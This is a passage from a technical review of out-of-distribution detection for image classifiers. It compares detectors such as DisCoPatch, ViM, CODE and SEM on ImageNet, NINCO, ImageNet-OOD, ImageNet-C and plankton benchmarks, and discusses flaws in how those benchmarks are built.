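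To test whether the patches need to be normalised together, the researchers retrained the network with instance normalisation, which normalises each patch separately. Average AUROC fell from 95.1% to 92.8% on near-OOD images and from 97.2% to 86.2% on corruptions, so comparing patches with each other helps mainly with corruptions. The detector doesn't use the patches' positions and would give the same score if the 64 patches were in a different order, so it can use spatial structure only within a patch.

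### DisCoPatch on novel classes

The ID images were ImageNet photographs. In the table, each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95. The other detectors are post-hoc methods on classifiers, and the last column shows the one with the highest AUROC:

| OOD images | DisCoPatch | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 95.8%, 19.8% | 89.4%, 47.9% (RankFeat) |
| NINCO (near) | 94.3%, 39.0% | 93.7%, 28.9% (NNGuide) |
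| iNaturalist (far) | 99.1%, 3.6% | 99.9%, 1.8% (NNGuide) |
| Textures (far) | 96.4%, 18.9% | 98.0%, 10.7% (FDBD) |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 94.4%, 29.7% | 97.7%, 10.8% (NNGuide) |

DisCoPatch is clearly ahead only on SSB-hard. On NINCO, its AUROC is slightly higher than NNGuide's, but it accepts ten percentage points more of the OOD images.

DisCoPatch is also fast, taking 1.56 milliseconds per image, compared with about 11 for detectors on a ResNet-50. The comparison slightly favors DisCoPatch, because the ResNet-50 also produces the label, while DisCoPatch would have to run in addition to a classifier.

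### DisCoPatch on each corruption

In the corruption test, the OOD images were ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five severities. The table shows DisCoPatch's AUROC at the mildest and strongest severity, its averages over all five severities, and the average for RankFeat, the best of the other detectors. RankFeat is a post-hoc method that removes the dominant pattern from a classifier's features.

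| Corruption | Mildest | Strongest | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | RankFeat, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.3% | 93.8% |
| Impulse noise | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 96.4% |
| Shot noise | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 94.0% |
| Speckle noise | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 1.6% | 92.2% |
| Glass blur | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 2.3% | 95.3% |
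| Fog | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 89.1% |
| Defocus blur | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 4.1% | 92.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 4.5% | 91.0% |
| Zoom blur | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 4.9% | 92.5% |
| Motion blur | 97.9% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 5.2% | 91.9% |
| Frost | 95.9% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 7.1% | 94.8% |
| Snow | 96.1% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 8.6% | 94.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 96.9% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 9.4% | 89.3% |
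| Contrast | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 16.2% | 89.1% |
| Pixelation | 95.9% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 14.3% | 90.6% |
| Saturation | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 16.3% | 84.9% |
| Spatter | 93.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 17.9% | 89.4% |
| Brightness | 91.4% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 29.3% | 85.0% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 78.1% | 81.8% | 54.7% | 88.7% |

The average over all corruptions is 97.2%, compared with 91.3% for RankFeat. (The paper's abstract gives 95.5%, which doesn't match its tables.) Noise and blur change the amount of fine detail, and training on the artificial patches made the detector sensitive to such changes.

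JPEG compression is the only corruption on which RankFeat does better, and the only one that becomes steadily harder to detect as it gets stronger. This may be because JPEG removes fine detail inside small blocks but adds edges between them, and the two changes could partly cancel out. The rebuilt and generated patches are also unlikely to contain such blocks.

DisCoPatch detects even the mildest brightening with an AUROC of 91.4%, which is harder to explain, because such a change leaves fine detail almost intact and batch normalisation should remove much of any uniform change. Oddly, it also detects images from SSB-hard, a near-OOD collection, more easily than those from OpenImage-O. Differences in file processing might explain both results. The paper links to a copy of ImageNet already reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, while the novel classes and the corrupted photographs came from other downloads.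 A detector this sensitive to fine detail could respond to traces of resizing or compression. Running undamaged ImageNet photographs through the same processing as the OOD images and counting how many DisCoPatch flags would settle the question.

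## Tests on classes absent from training

A detector can do well on images of novel classes because it recognises unfamiliar objects, or merely because the test images come from another camera, website or resizing program. To tell these apart, a test has to vary the class and keep everything else as constant as possible. A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the known classes and train the classifier on them.
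2. Collect images of other classes, and check that none of them also shows a known class.
3. Choose the detector's settings without using the OOD images in the test.
4. Set the threshold on ID images that the classifier did not train on.
5. Repeat the training and report how much the results vary.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a common test platform of this kind. For CIFAR-10, it reserves 1,000 ID images and 20 OOD classes for choosing settings, and none of those classes appears in the test. Methods that also train on OOD images get a separate set of classes, which does not overlap with the test classes. In the platform's first version, the OOD training and test classes did overlap, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

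Repeated training matters because some detectors' results vary widely between runs. In near-OOD tests on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of AUROC over three training runs was 0.25 points for maximum softmax probability and 4.83 points for the Gram detector. For the full ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues test pretrained networks, so they have no estimate of this variation.

OpenOOD's FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, which swaps the roles of ID and OOD images in the usual definition. The two definitions can give very different values. In a plankton test by Han, He and colleagues (*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, 2025), the detector OpenMax had an FPR95 of 89.04% by the usual definition and 17.32% by OpenOOD's.

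### What the test sets vary

Most test sets fall short on the second step. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed one of its thousand known classes. They then built their own set, NINCO, and checked every image in it. The table compares the main sets:

| OOD images | Content | What differs from the ID images | Showing a known class |
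|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, for CIFAR-10 | 100 other classes | Mainly the class, since both come from one larger collection | Not counted |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface pattern | Class, framing and source | 25.6% |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | Class, layout and source | 59.5% |
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | Class and source | 2.5% |
| SSB-Hard | About 1,000 classes close to known ones | Mainly the class | 41.6% |
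| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence | Class, selected to fool one network | 20.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes | Class and, for most images, source | None found |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images in 637 classes | Mainly the class | Not counted, but filtered by hand |

SSB-Hard, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD all come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains the thousand known classes. This keeps the image source constant but makes overlap with the known classes likely. SSB-Hard counts "rainbow lorikeet" as novel although "lorikeet" is a known class. Known objects also appear by accident in images of novel classes, such as a plate beside a table knife.

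### Known objects among the novel ones

These mistakes raise the measured error rates of good detectors. Suppose a detector rejected every truly novel image in Places and accepted 95% of the images that show a known class, as it does with other ID images. Images that show a known class make up 59.5% of the set, so its FPR95 would be 0.595 × 95%, or about 57%. Several detectors described earlier had error rates between 55% and 66% on Places with ImageNet as the training set, so they may have been right to accept many of the images counted as errors.

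A stronger classifier can even score worse than a weaker one when the test images contain objects from the training classes. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that the detector rejected the image, which counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images with known objects from their sample of Places, the transformer's FPR95 fell by about 20 points with maximum softmax probability and 26 with the Mahalanobis distance. The contaminated images had therefore also hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

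The same mistakes can reveal that a detector relies on the wrong cue. If 41.6% of SSB-Hard images look like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector of novel classes would rank the other 58.4% correctly and do no better than chance on these, for an AUROC of about 79%. DisCoPatch, which compares patches of one image, reached 95.8%. Even if it ranked every novel image correctly, it must have ranked the images with known objects as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs about 90% of the time. Some of those images show the known object only in the background, so flagging them is more reasonable. Still, the result fits the suspicion that DisCoPatch responds partly to how the files were processed.

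### Traces of resizing and image source

Resizing can also leave visible artefacts. Zhang and colleagues exclude two once-popular sets, resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, because their artefacts make detection trivial. Such artefacts may partly explain why the Gram detector did much better on shrunken LSUN scenes than on cropped ones.

Differences in source are harder to see. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove them by taking novel classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those of the known classes. They excluded every class that was broader or narrower than a known class, along with lookalikes such as violas, which people confuse with violins. They also excluded all living things, because their categories overlap irregularly. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but the label hierarchy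 does not connect the two.

They then compared nine scores on thirteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for seven of them on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs from a different source:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Max-Cosine (angle between features and class weights) | 85.8% | 80.7% |
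| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

On OpenImage-O, the best score beats maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest gain is 0.9 points. (The paper's text gives 0.7, which is the gain from using the highest logit.)

The two sets differ in both their classes and their source, so this comparison alone does not prove that source explains the gap. Two further experiments make that explanation more likely. In the first, Yang and colleagues matched images of novel classes from ImageNet-OOD with drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes that were equally far from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the novel classes.

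In the second, they enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the enlarged version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

Even a real gain in AUROC may not come from better detection of novel classes. The highest logit improved slightly on maximum softmax probability because it ranked misclassified ImageNet photographs higher, which raises AUROC since they count as ID. It ranked novel images no lower. This change is harmful if the goal is to catch the classifier's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images as ones to detect, maximum softmax probability scored 86.9% and the highest logit 84.1%.

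ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, so it cannot test whether a detector flags a new breed of dog. The researchers spent only six hours on the final review of more than 30,000 images, so some objects from the training classes may remain in the backgrounds.

### Results on NINCO

NINCO complements ImageNet-OOD, since more than half of its classes are species. The table gives FPR95, in the usual direction, averaged over the 64 classes. Some of the networks trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet, and relative cosine compares the direction of the feature vector with the average direction of each class:

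| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | ViM | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 85.9% | 78.6% | 62.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7% | 89.1% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 58.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 47.2% | 43.3% | 51.8% | 49.6% | 41.5% | 42.6% |
| ViT-B | 69.5% | 68.1% | 73.6% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B, pretrained | 51.9% | 36.9% | 62.7% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 45.0% |

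On the two convolutional networks without pretraining, only relative cosine outperforms maximum softmax probability, which agrees well with the results on ImageNet-OOD. Pretraining helps far more than any change of score does on those networks. Pretrained networks could have an unfair advantage, because ImageNet-21K contains some of NINCO's classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear sign that they gained more on those classes than on the others.

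The pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis distance performed best on average, but it failed almost completely on some classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, which networks often misclassify as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they misclassify as bagels. The seals are distinguishable in principle, since a transformer trained to classify images into the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of them as fur seals.

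Methods that worked on photographs could also fail on simple artificial images. With the ConvNeXt-B without pretraining, both the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every plain black, white or grey image as in-distribution. A camera with a covered lens would produce a similar image.

### Standings on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. These are some of their AUROCs, from a ResNet-18 for the first two columns and a ResNet-50 for the others:

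| Method | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 83.34% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 82.50% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 81.57% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 78.68% | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 81.87% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 82.38% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
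| Gram | 58.66% | 67.67% | 61.70% | 79.71% |
| Rotation prediction | 92.68% | 81.59% | 76.52% | 90.00% |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet but one of the worst on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD results on ImageNet look poor for every method, but half of the average comes from SSB-Hard, which has so many mislabelled images that even a perfect detector would score well below 100% on it.

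Two rows are directly relevant to spatial structure. Rotation prediction, which was added here to the classifier's usual training, improves on maximum softmax probability by almost five points on CIFAR-10 but by only half a point on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The Gram detector does badly in every column. Its far-OOD AUROC of 71.73% on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the low error rates Sastry and Oore reported on similar images, so the two implementations may differ in an important way.

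Improving how the classifier is trained can help detection as much as improving the detection score. Combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16%.

Near-OOD images are still harder to detect in more recent work. DAVIS, for example, accepted about three quarters of them as ID on a ResNet-50. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, July 2026) tested a score that follows an image's features from layer to layer. A small second network, trained on ID images, predicts each layer's features from the previous layer's, and large errors suggest an unfamiliar image. The researchers added this score to existing detectors on 38 networks, 17 of them convolutional, and averaged the results over 152 combinations of network and training set.

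With nearest neighbours, FPR95 fell from 51.9% to 46.6% on near-OOD images and from 29.2% to 18.5% on far-OOD images. With a recent version of the Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 42.9% to 40.8% on near-OOD images and from 24.8% to 19.2% on far-OOD images. These figures are best compared only with each other, because OpenOOD uses a reversed definition. The researchers suggest that a near-OOD image often follows the usual path of a similar known class through the network, which makes its path less useful for detecting it.

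### Plankton

Rankings change again outside everyday photographs. Han and colleagues divided underwater images from a bay in southern China into 54 known classes of plankton, 26 near-OOD classes, which were mostly other plankton, and 12 far-OOD classes such as bubbles and fish eggs. They tested 22 post-hoc detectors on nine networks, eight of them convolutional, and trained each network three times. The first two columns below give near-OOD AUROCs on plankton, and the last repeats OpenOOD's near-OOD results for ImageNet:

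| Detector | Plankton, ResNet-18 | Plankton, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 95.09% | 92.49% | 73.07% |
| Energy | 94.60% | 93.83% | 75.89% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.96% | 94.85% | 71.10% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.87% | 93.39% | 76.02% |
| ReAct | 93.72% | 71.25% | 77.38% |
| ViM | 91.94% | 94.01% | 72.08% |
| ASH | 87.14% | 53.95% | 78.17% |

On the ResNet-50, the ranking of the methods nearly reverses between the two domains. ASH goes from first on ImageNet to barely better than chance on plankton, while nearest neighbours goes from last in this table to first. Changing only the network also matters, as ReAct scores more than 22 points lower on the ResNet-50 than on the ResNet-18. Small leads are weaker evidence, since DICE's advantage over energy on the ResNet-18 is about the size of the variation between training runs.

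Han and colleagues name ViM as the best method overall, with a near-OOD AUROC of 96.26%, but that figure comes from a DenseNet-169, the network on which ViM did best. On the ResNet-18, ViM did worse than maximum softmax probability, so someone with a fixed classifier needs the result for that classifier. These best-of-nine figures are also somewhat optimistic, like DAVIS's results with its best partners.

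### When novel images are rare

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common novel images are, which AUROC and FPR95 do not take into account. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show novel classes. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images and has an FPR95 of 40% catches 60 of the novel images. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which adds 495 false alarms, so only about 11% of its 555 alarms are correct.

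Improving FPR95 alone cannot solve this, because even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 495 false alarms while catching all 100 novel images, so 17% of its alarms would be right. The threshold has to change too. On near-OOD plankton, ViM accepts 23.08% of OOD images when it accepts 95% of ID images, and 64.25% when it accepts 99%. If 1% of images are novel, raising the ID acceptance rate from 95% to 99% would increase the share of correct alarms from about 13% to 27%, but reduce the number of novel images caught from 77 to 36.

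In plankton monitoring the imbalance is reversed, because most pictures show debris. If 9,000 of 10,000 images showed bubbles and particles, ViM, with an FPR95 of 13.82% on these images, would accept 1,244 of them and 950 of the 1,000 pictures of known plankton. More than half of the accepted images would be debris, even though ViM's AUROC on this task is 97.57%.

### Showing that spatial structure causes a gain

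A detector that reads a whole feature map can use spatial structure, meaning the arrangement of positions. It also receives more numbers than a detector that reads channel means, and it may have more adjustable weights, so it may perform better for reasons unrelated to spatial structure.

De la Jara and colleagues state the distinction exactly for the order of layers, and the same identity applies to positions. Let A record whether an image is ID or OOD, let T be the local feature vectors in their places, and let B be the same vectors as an unordered set. Then:

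I(A; T) = I(A; B) + I(A; T | B)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is the information the arrangement adds once the values are known.

A shuffling test must use a new random order for each image. For example, a map might have two positions, with familiar images always giving (4, 0) and unfamiliar ones always giving (0, 4). If the two kinds are equally common, B provides no information about which kind an image is, because the unordered values are the same, while T provides one full bit, enough to separate them perfectly. Swapping the positions in every image leaves the kinds just as easy to separate, because a detector can learn the swapped pattern just as easily. Swapping them at random in half the images of each kind removes the whole bit.

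For a convolutional classifier with 2,048 maps of seven by seven positions, the test needs three detectors of equal capacity:

| Detector | Input |
|---|---|
| Global | The 2,048 channel means |
| Unordered | The 49 local vectors, in a new random order for each image |
| Ordered | The 49 local vectors in their places |

If the unordered detector beats the global one, local values help detection. If the ordered detector beats the unordered one, the arrangement of those values helps too. The unordered detector must be trained on shuffled maps, because shuffling only at test time would make even familiar images look strange. The shuffle should move all the channels at a position together, to preserve information about which features occur in the same place.

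De la Jara and colleagues proposed a related experiment but did not run it. Their scores use pooled features, which discard position. They suggest tracking local features through the layers and comparing global, local and combined scores with a control of equal capacity that uses only the final layer's local features. This comparison would show whether tracking features through the layers adds information beyond the final map. Adding a version with shuffled positions would test whether the spatial arrangement also contributes.

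Object photographs often have their subject near the centre, while pictures of scenes have content across the whole frame. An ordered detector could separate the two by composition alone, so the comparison should use novel classes from the same source as the known ones.

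## Tests on corrupted images

Tests on corrupted images do the reverse of tests on novel classes: they keep the object and change the quality of the picture.

### ImageNet-C

The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They damaged the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways at five severities each, which makes 75 combinations:

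| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a fast approach |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Different lighting, local stretching, an enlarged small image, file compression |

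The collection also includes one extra corruption type per group, for a total of 19. Its designers discourage training on any of these corruptions, because the collection is meant to measure how networks handle corruptions they haven't seen before.

ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage. A detector sensitive to compression could flag the photograph because of that damage rather than the noise.

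### What corruption does to neighbouring pixels

Suppose a row of eight pixels crosses the edge of an object. The table shows the row before and after three kinds of damage, with the correlation between adjacent pixels, ρ(1), and the differences between adjacent pixels:

| Row | Pixels | Variance | ρ(1) | Mean difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 2 2 2 8 8 8 8 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 6 |
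| Noise | 4 0 0 4 10 6 6 10 | 13 | 0.45 | 3.14 | 6 |
| Blur | 2 2 2 4 6 8 8 8 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Half the contrast | 3.5 3.5 3.5 3.5 6.5 6.5 6.5 6.5 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 3 |

The noise adds or subtracts 2 at each pixel. If noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it increases the variance but on average adds nothing to the covariance between neighbours. For an original variance v and noise variance s², the expected correlation is:

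ρ_noisy(d) = ρ(d) × v / (v + s²)

That gives 0.49 here. The row has 0.45 because eight pixels are too few for the noise to average out.

The blur replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, which makes adjacent pixels more alike. Halving the contrast shrinks the covariance and the variance by the same factor, so the correlation doesn't change.

Pixelation makes the pixels in a block identical but can create a jump at the block's border. With blocks of four pixels, the smooth row 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 becomes 2.5 2.5 2.5 2.5 6.5 6.5 6.5 6.5. Both rows happen to have ρ(1) = 5/7, so the average correlation does not reveal the change. In a photograph with fine detail, pixelation would usually raise the correlation.

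The last two columns of the table are permutation-invariant statistics of a map of differences. A detector can use the mean to recognise the noise and the maximum to recognise the blur, without recording any positions.

Corruptions also differ in which spatial frequencies they change, meaning how quickly brightness varies across the image. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) compared CIFAR-10 with corrupted copies and found that brightness and contrast corruptions mainly changed low frequencies, defocus blur and pixelation middle ones, and Gaussian and impulse noise high ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that removing high frequencies before classification helped with noise and blur but hurt with fog and contrast. A detector that measures only fine detail will therefore probably detect some corruptions better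 than others.

Some of these corruptions affect OOD scores even in untrained networks. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, tested five ResNet-50s with random weights on severely corrupted images. These networks have learned no classes, so no image should score as more out-of-distribution than another. But blurred images scored as more out-of-distribution than clean ones and noisy images as less so, while detection of novel classes was near chance. Noise probably strengthens the responses of filters that compare neighbouring values, and blur weakens them, whatever the filters have learned.

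### Three goals

A detector's user may want to find damage, mistakes or novel classes. The table gives the correct decision for each goal:

| Image | Find damage | Find mistakes | Find novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Noisy dog, labelled "dog" | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Noisy dog, labelled "cat" | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| Clear sofa, labelled "dog" | Accept | Flag | Flag |

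The best argument for detecting image damage is that operators can do maintenance, such as cleaning a lens, before the classifier starts making mistakes. The test labels are also simple, since they do not depend on any classifier.

Detecting misclassified images makes sense when people act on the label. A wrong label does the same harm whether noise or a novel object caused it, and a correct label is useful even on a poor photograph. However, which images should be rejected then depends on the classifier, and an image it labels correctly by luck counts as one to accept.

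Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors should flag images of new classes, not corrupted images of known ones. They say that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. They add that systems usually withhold a label from flagged images, so flagging the blurred dog wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it. This goal also suits someone collecting examples of new classes, who does not need corrupted images of known ones. It is hardest to defend at the highest severities, where the damage may leave nothing recognisable.

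### The same scores under two goals

Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of goal matters. They mixed ImageNet-C with the novel classes of ImageNet-OOD and computed the same nine scores on the same convolutional networks as in their earlier comparison. For finding mistakes, they counted correctly classified ImageNet-C images as ID and everything else as OOD. For finding novel classes, they counted all of ImageNet-C as ID. These are some of the average AUROCs:

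| Score | Find mistakes | Find novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.8% | 55.5% |
| Energy | 75.5% | 51.5% |
| Max-Cosine | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| ViM | 70.7% | 46.4% |
| ReAct | 60.2% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.9% | 39.7% |

The two columns differ only in their labels. Maximum softmax probability is fairly good at detecting mistakes (first column) but barely better than chance at detecting novel classes (second column). ViM, ReAct and nearest neighbours score below 50% in the second column, so they tend to rank a novel object as more familiar than a corrupted image of a known one.

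Finding mistakes and finding novel classes are partly conflicting goals. Suppose a classifier correctly labels half of the corrupted images from known classes, and a detector perfectly separates correct from incorrect labels but cannot tell misclassified known images from novel ones. Its AUROC is 100% for finding mistakes but only 75% for finding novel classes, because half of the known images score the same as the novel ones.

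None of the nine scores uses the arrangement of positions. DisCoPatch, which compares patches of one image, detects damage well, so it would probably flag many corrupted images of known classes when the goal is to find novel classes.

### Estimating the error rate of a batch

For the ageing surveillance camera, Techapanurak and Okatani averaged an OOD score over a batch of recent images, then used a small second network to predict the classifier's error rate from that average. They trained this network on labelled batches with known corruptions.

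In each run, they divided the 19 corruption types into six for training and 13 for testing, at all five severities. This gave 30 batches for training and validation and 65 for the test. They repeated the procedure with 20 different divisions, using a ResNet-50. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true error rates, in percentage points. The food classifier had 46 classes and started from an ImageNet network:

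| Score | ImageNet | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Mahalanobis, layers added equally | 15.1 | 15.6 |

Monte Carlo dropout averages the confidence over several runs with randomly disabled connections. Cosine similarity requires a different final layer, so it is not post-hoc.

The Mahalanobis distance did poorly because it responds to unusual features even when the classifier can still label the image. The study included no detector that uses the arrangement of positions.

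Artificial corruptions also helped predict the effect of a real change of camera. Techapanurak and Okatani trained a classifier on product photographs from Amazon and the second network on corrupted copies of them. They tested batches of 50 photographs of the same 31 kinds of object, taken with a webcam or a digital camera. With cosine similarity, the average gap was 5.6 points for a classifier trained from scratch and 8.5 points for one pretrained on ImageNet.

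### Full-spectrum evaluation

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed full-spectrum evaluation, which tests how well a detector finds novel classes. It adds altered images of known classes, such as blurred photos of dogs, to the ID test set and leaves the OOD set unchanged, so a detector scores lower if it flags the altered images as OOD.

Their experiment with handwritten digits shows that a detector can do well on an ordinary test but much worse when the ID set includes digits from other sources. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer of a small convolutional network, and measured how typical these values were of the training digits. With letters and clothing as OOD images, this method reached an AUROC of 99.78%, although such statistics contain little information about which digit an image shows. When they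 added digits from house numbers and postal mail to the ID set, the method's AUROC fell to 70.27%, and the energy score's AUROC fell from 99.49% to 31.56%.

Their own detector, SEM, tries to remove the influence of image style:

S(x) = log p(z) − log p(s)

Here z is the vector of final features and s contains the first-layer means and standard deviations. An unusual style lowers both terms, so its effect should partly cancel. SEM also needs further training of the classifier. On the full-spectrum digit test, SEM reached 88.47% and log p(z) alone reached 87.28%, so the subtraction added little.

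For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the in-distribution images also included ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Near-OOD AUROC was 75.73% for SEM, 72.50% for the Mahalanobis distance, 71.55% for maximum softmax probability and 65.91% for energy.

Zhang and colleagues extended the evaluation to ImageNet. They added 10,000 ImageNet-C images, spread evenly over the 75 combinations, as well as artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of known classes. These are AUROCs for three post-hoc scores on a ResNet-50. GradNorm uses the gradients of the last layer, and SHE compares features with patterns stored from training images:

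| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

Most methods lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS, which trains the classifier with broader groups of classes, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. Training with AugMix raised SHE to 69.66%, the best full-spectrum near-OOD result in the study. The added images include art and new photographs, so these losses do not measure the effect of corruption alone.

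More recent full-spectrum tests provide little evidence on spatial detectors. Guglielmo and Masana's 2026 comparison included the Gram detector, which ranked near the bottom on ImageNet. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-FS-X for networks that learn from images and text. This benchmark matches the style of the novel images to that of the known ones, so style alone should not separate them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades how far each test image's content and style are from ImageNet, with eight levels for each. Hassan and colleagues' CIFAR results for DAVIS cover house numbers, scenes and textures, but no corrupted images of known classes.

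### CODE and confidence under increasing damage

In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) applied noise, blur, darkening and rotation to ID test images at gradually increasing strengths and checked whether the detector's average confidence fell steadily. Most corruption tests instead check whether a detector can separate two sets of images. The paper uses the Spearman rank correlation between corruption strength and average confidence, which is −1 if confidence falls at every step and +1 if it rises at every step. If confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50 as noise increases, the correlation is −0.8.

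They also proposed a detector, CODE, which looks for recurring parts of objects. It is post-hoc and works as follows:

1. For each class, learn four or six small filters on the last convolutional layer of the classifier. Training pushes each filter to respond in one small region and discourages several filters from choosing the same position.
2. Record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each filter's highest response over the training images of its class.
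3. For a test image, find each filter's highest response H and convert (H − μ)/σ to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function.
4. Average these values within each class, then weight the classes by their predicted probabilities.

A filter for a bird's wing contributes 0.5 when its response equals the mean and 0.12 when its response is two standard deviations below the mean. CODE can also show the user which parts it found, next to matching examples from the training set. But a filter's highest response does not depend on where it occurs, so CODE checks whether the parts are present, not whether they are in the right places.

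The table gives rank correlations for noise and blur, where negative values are the intended result:

| Detector | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Noise, CIFAR-100 | Noise, ImageNet | Blur, CIFAR-10 | Blur, CIFAR-100 | Blur, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE | −0.69 | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.88 | −0.78 | −0.93 |
| ViM | −0.78 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| Maximum softmax probability | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 | −0.88 | −0.78 | −1.00 |
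| Mahalanobis | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Gram | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | −1.00 | −0.83 | – |

The Gram detector's confidence rose at every step as noise increased, while the Mahalanobis distance tended to rate blurrier images as closer to the training data. The Gram detector ran out of time on ImageNet. Across all the image changes, with signs adjusted so that 1 is ideal, CODE averaged 0.75 and ViM 0.69. CODE's advantage came mainly from rotation, although ViM did better on noise for all three datasets.

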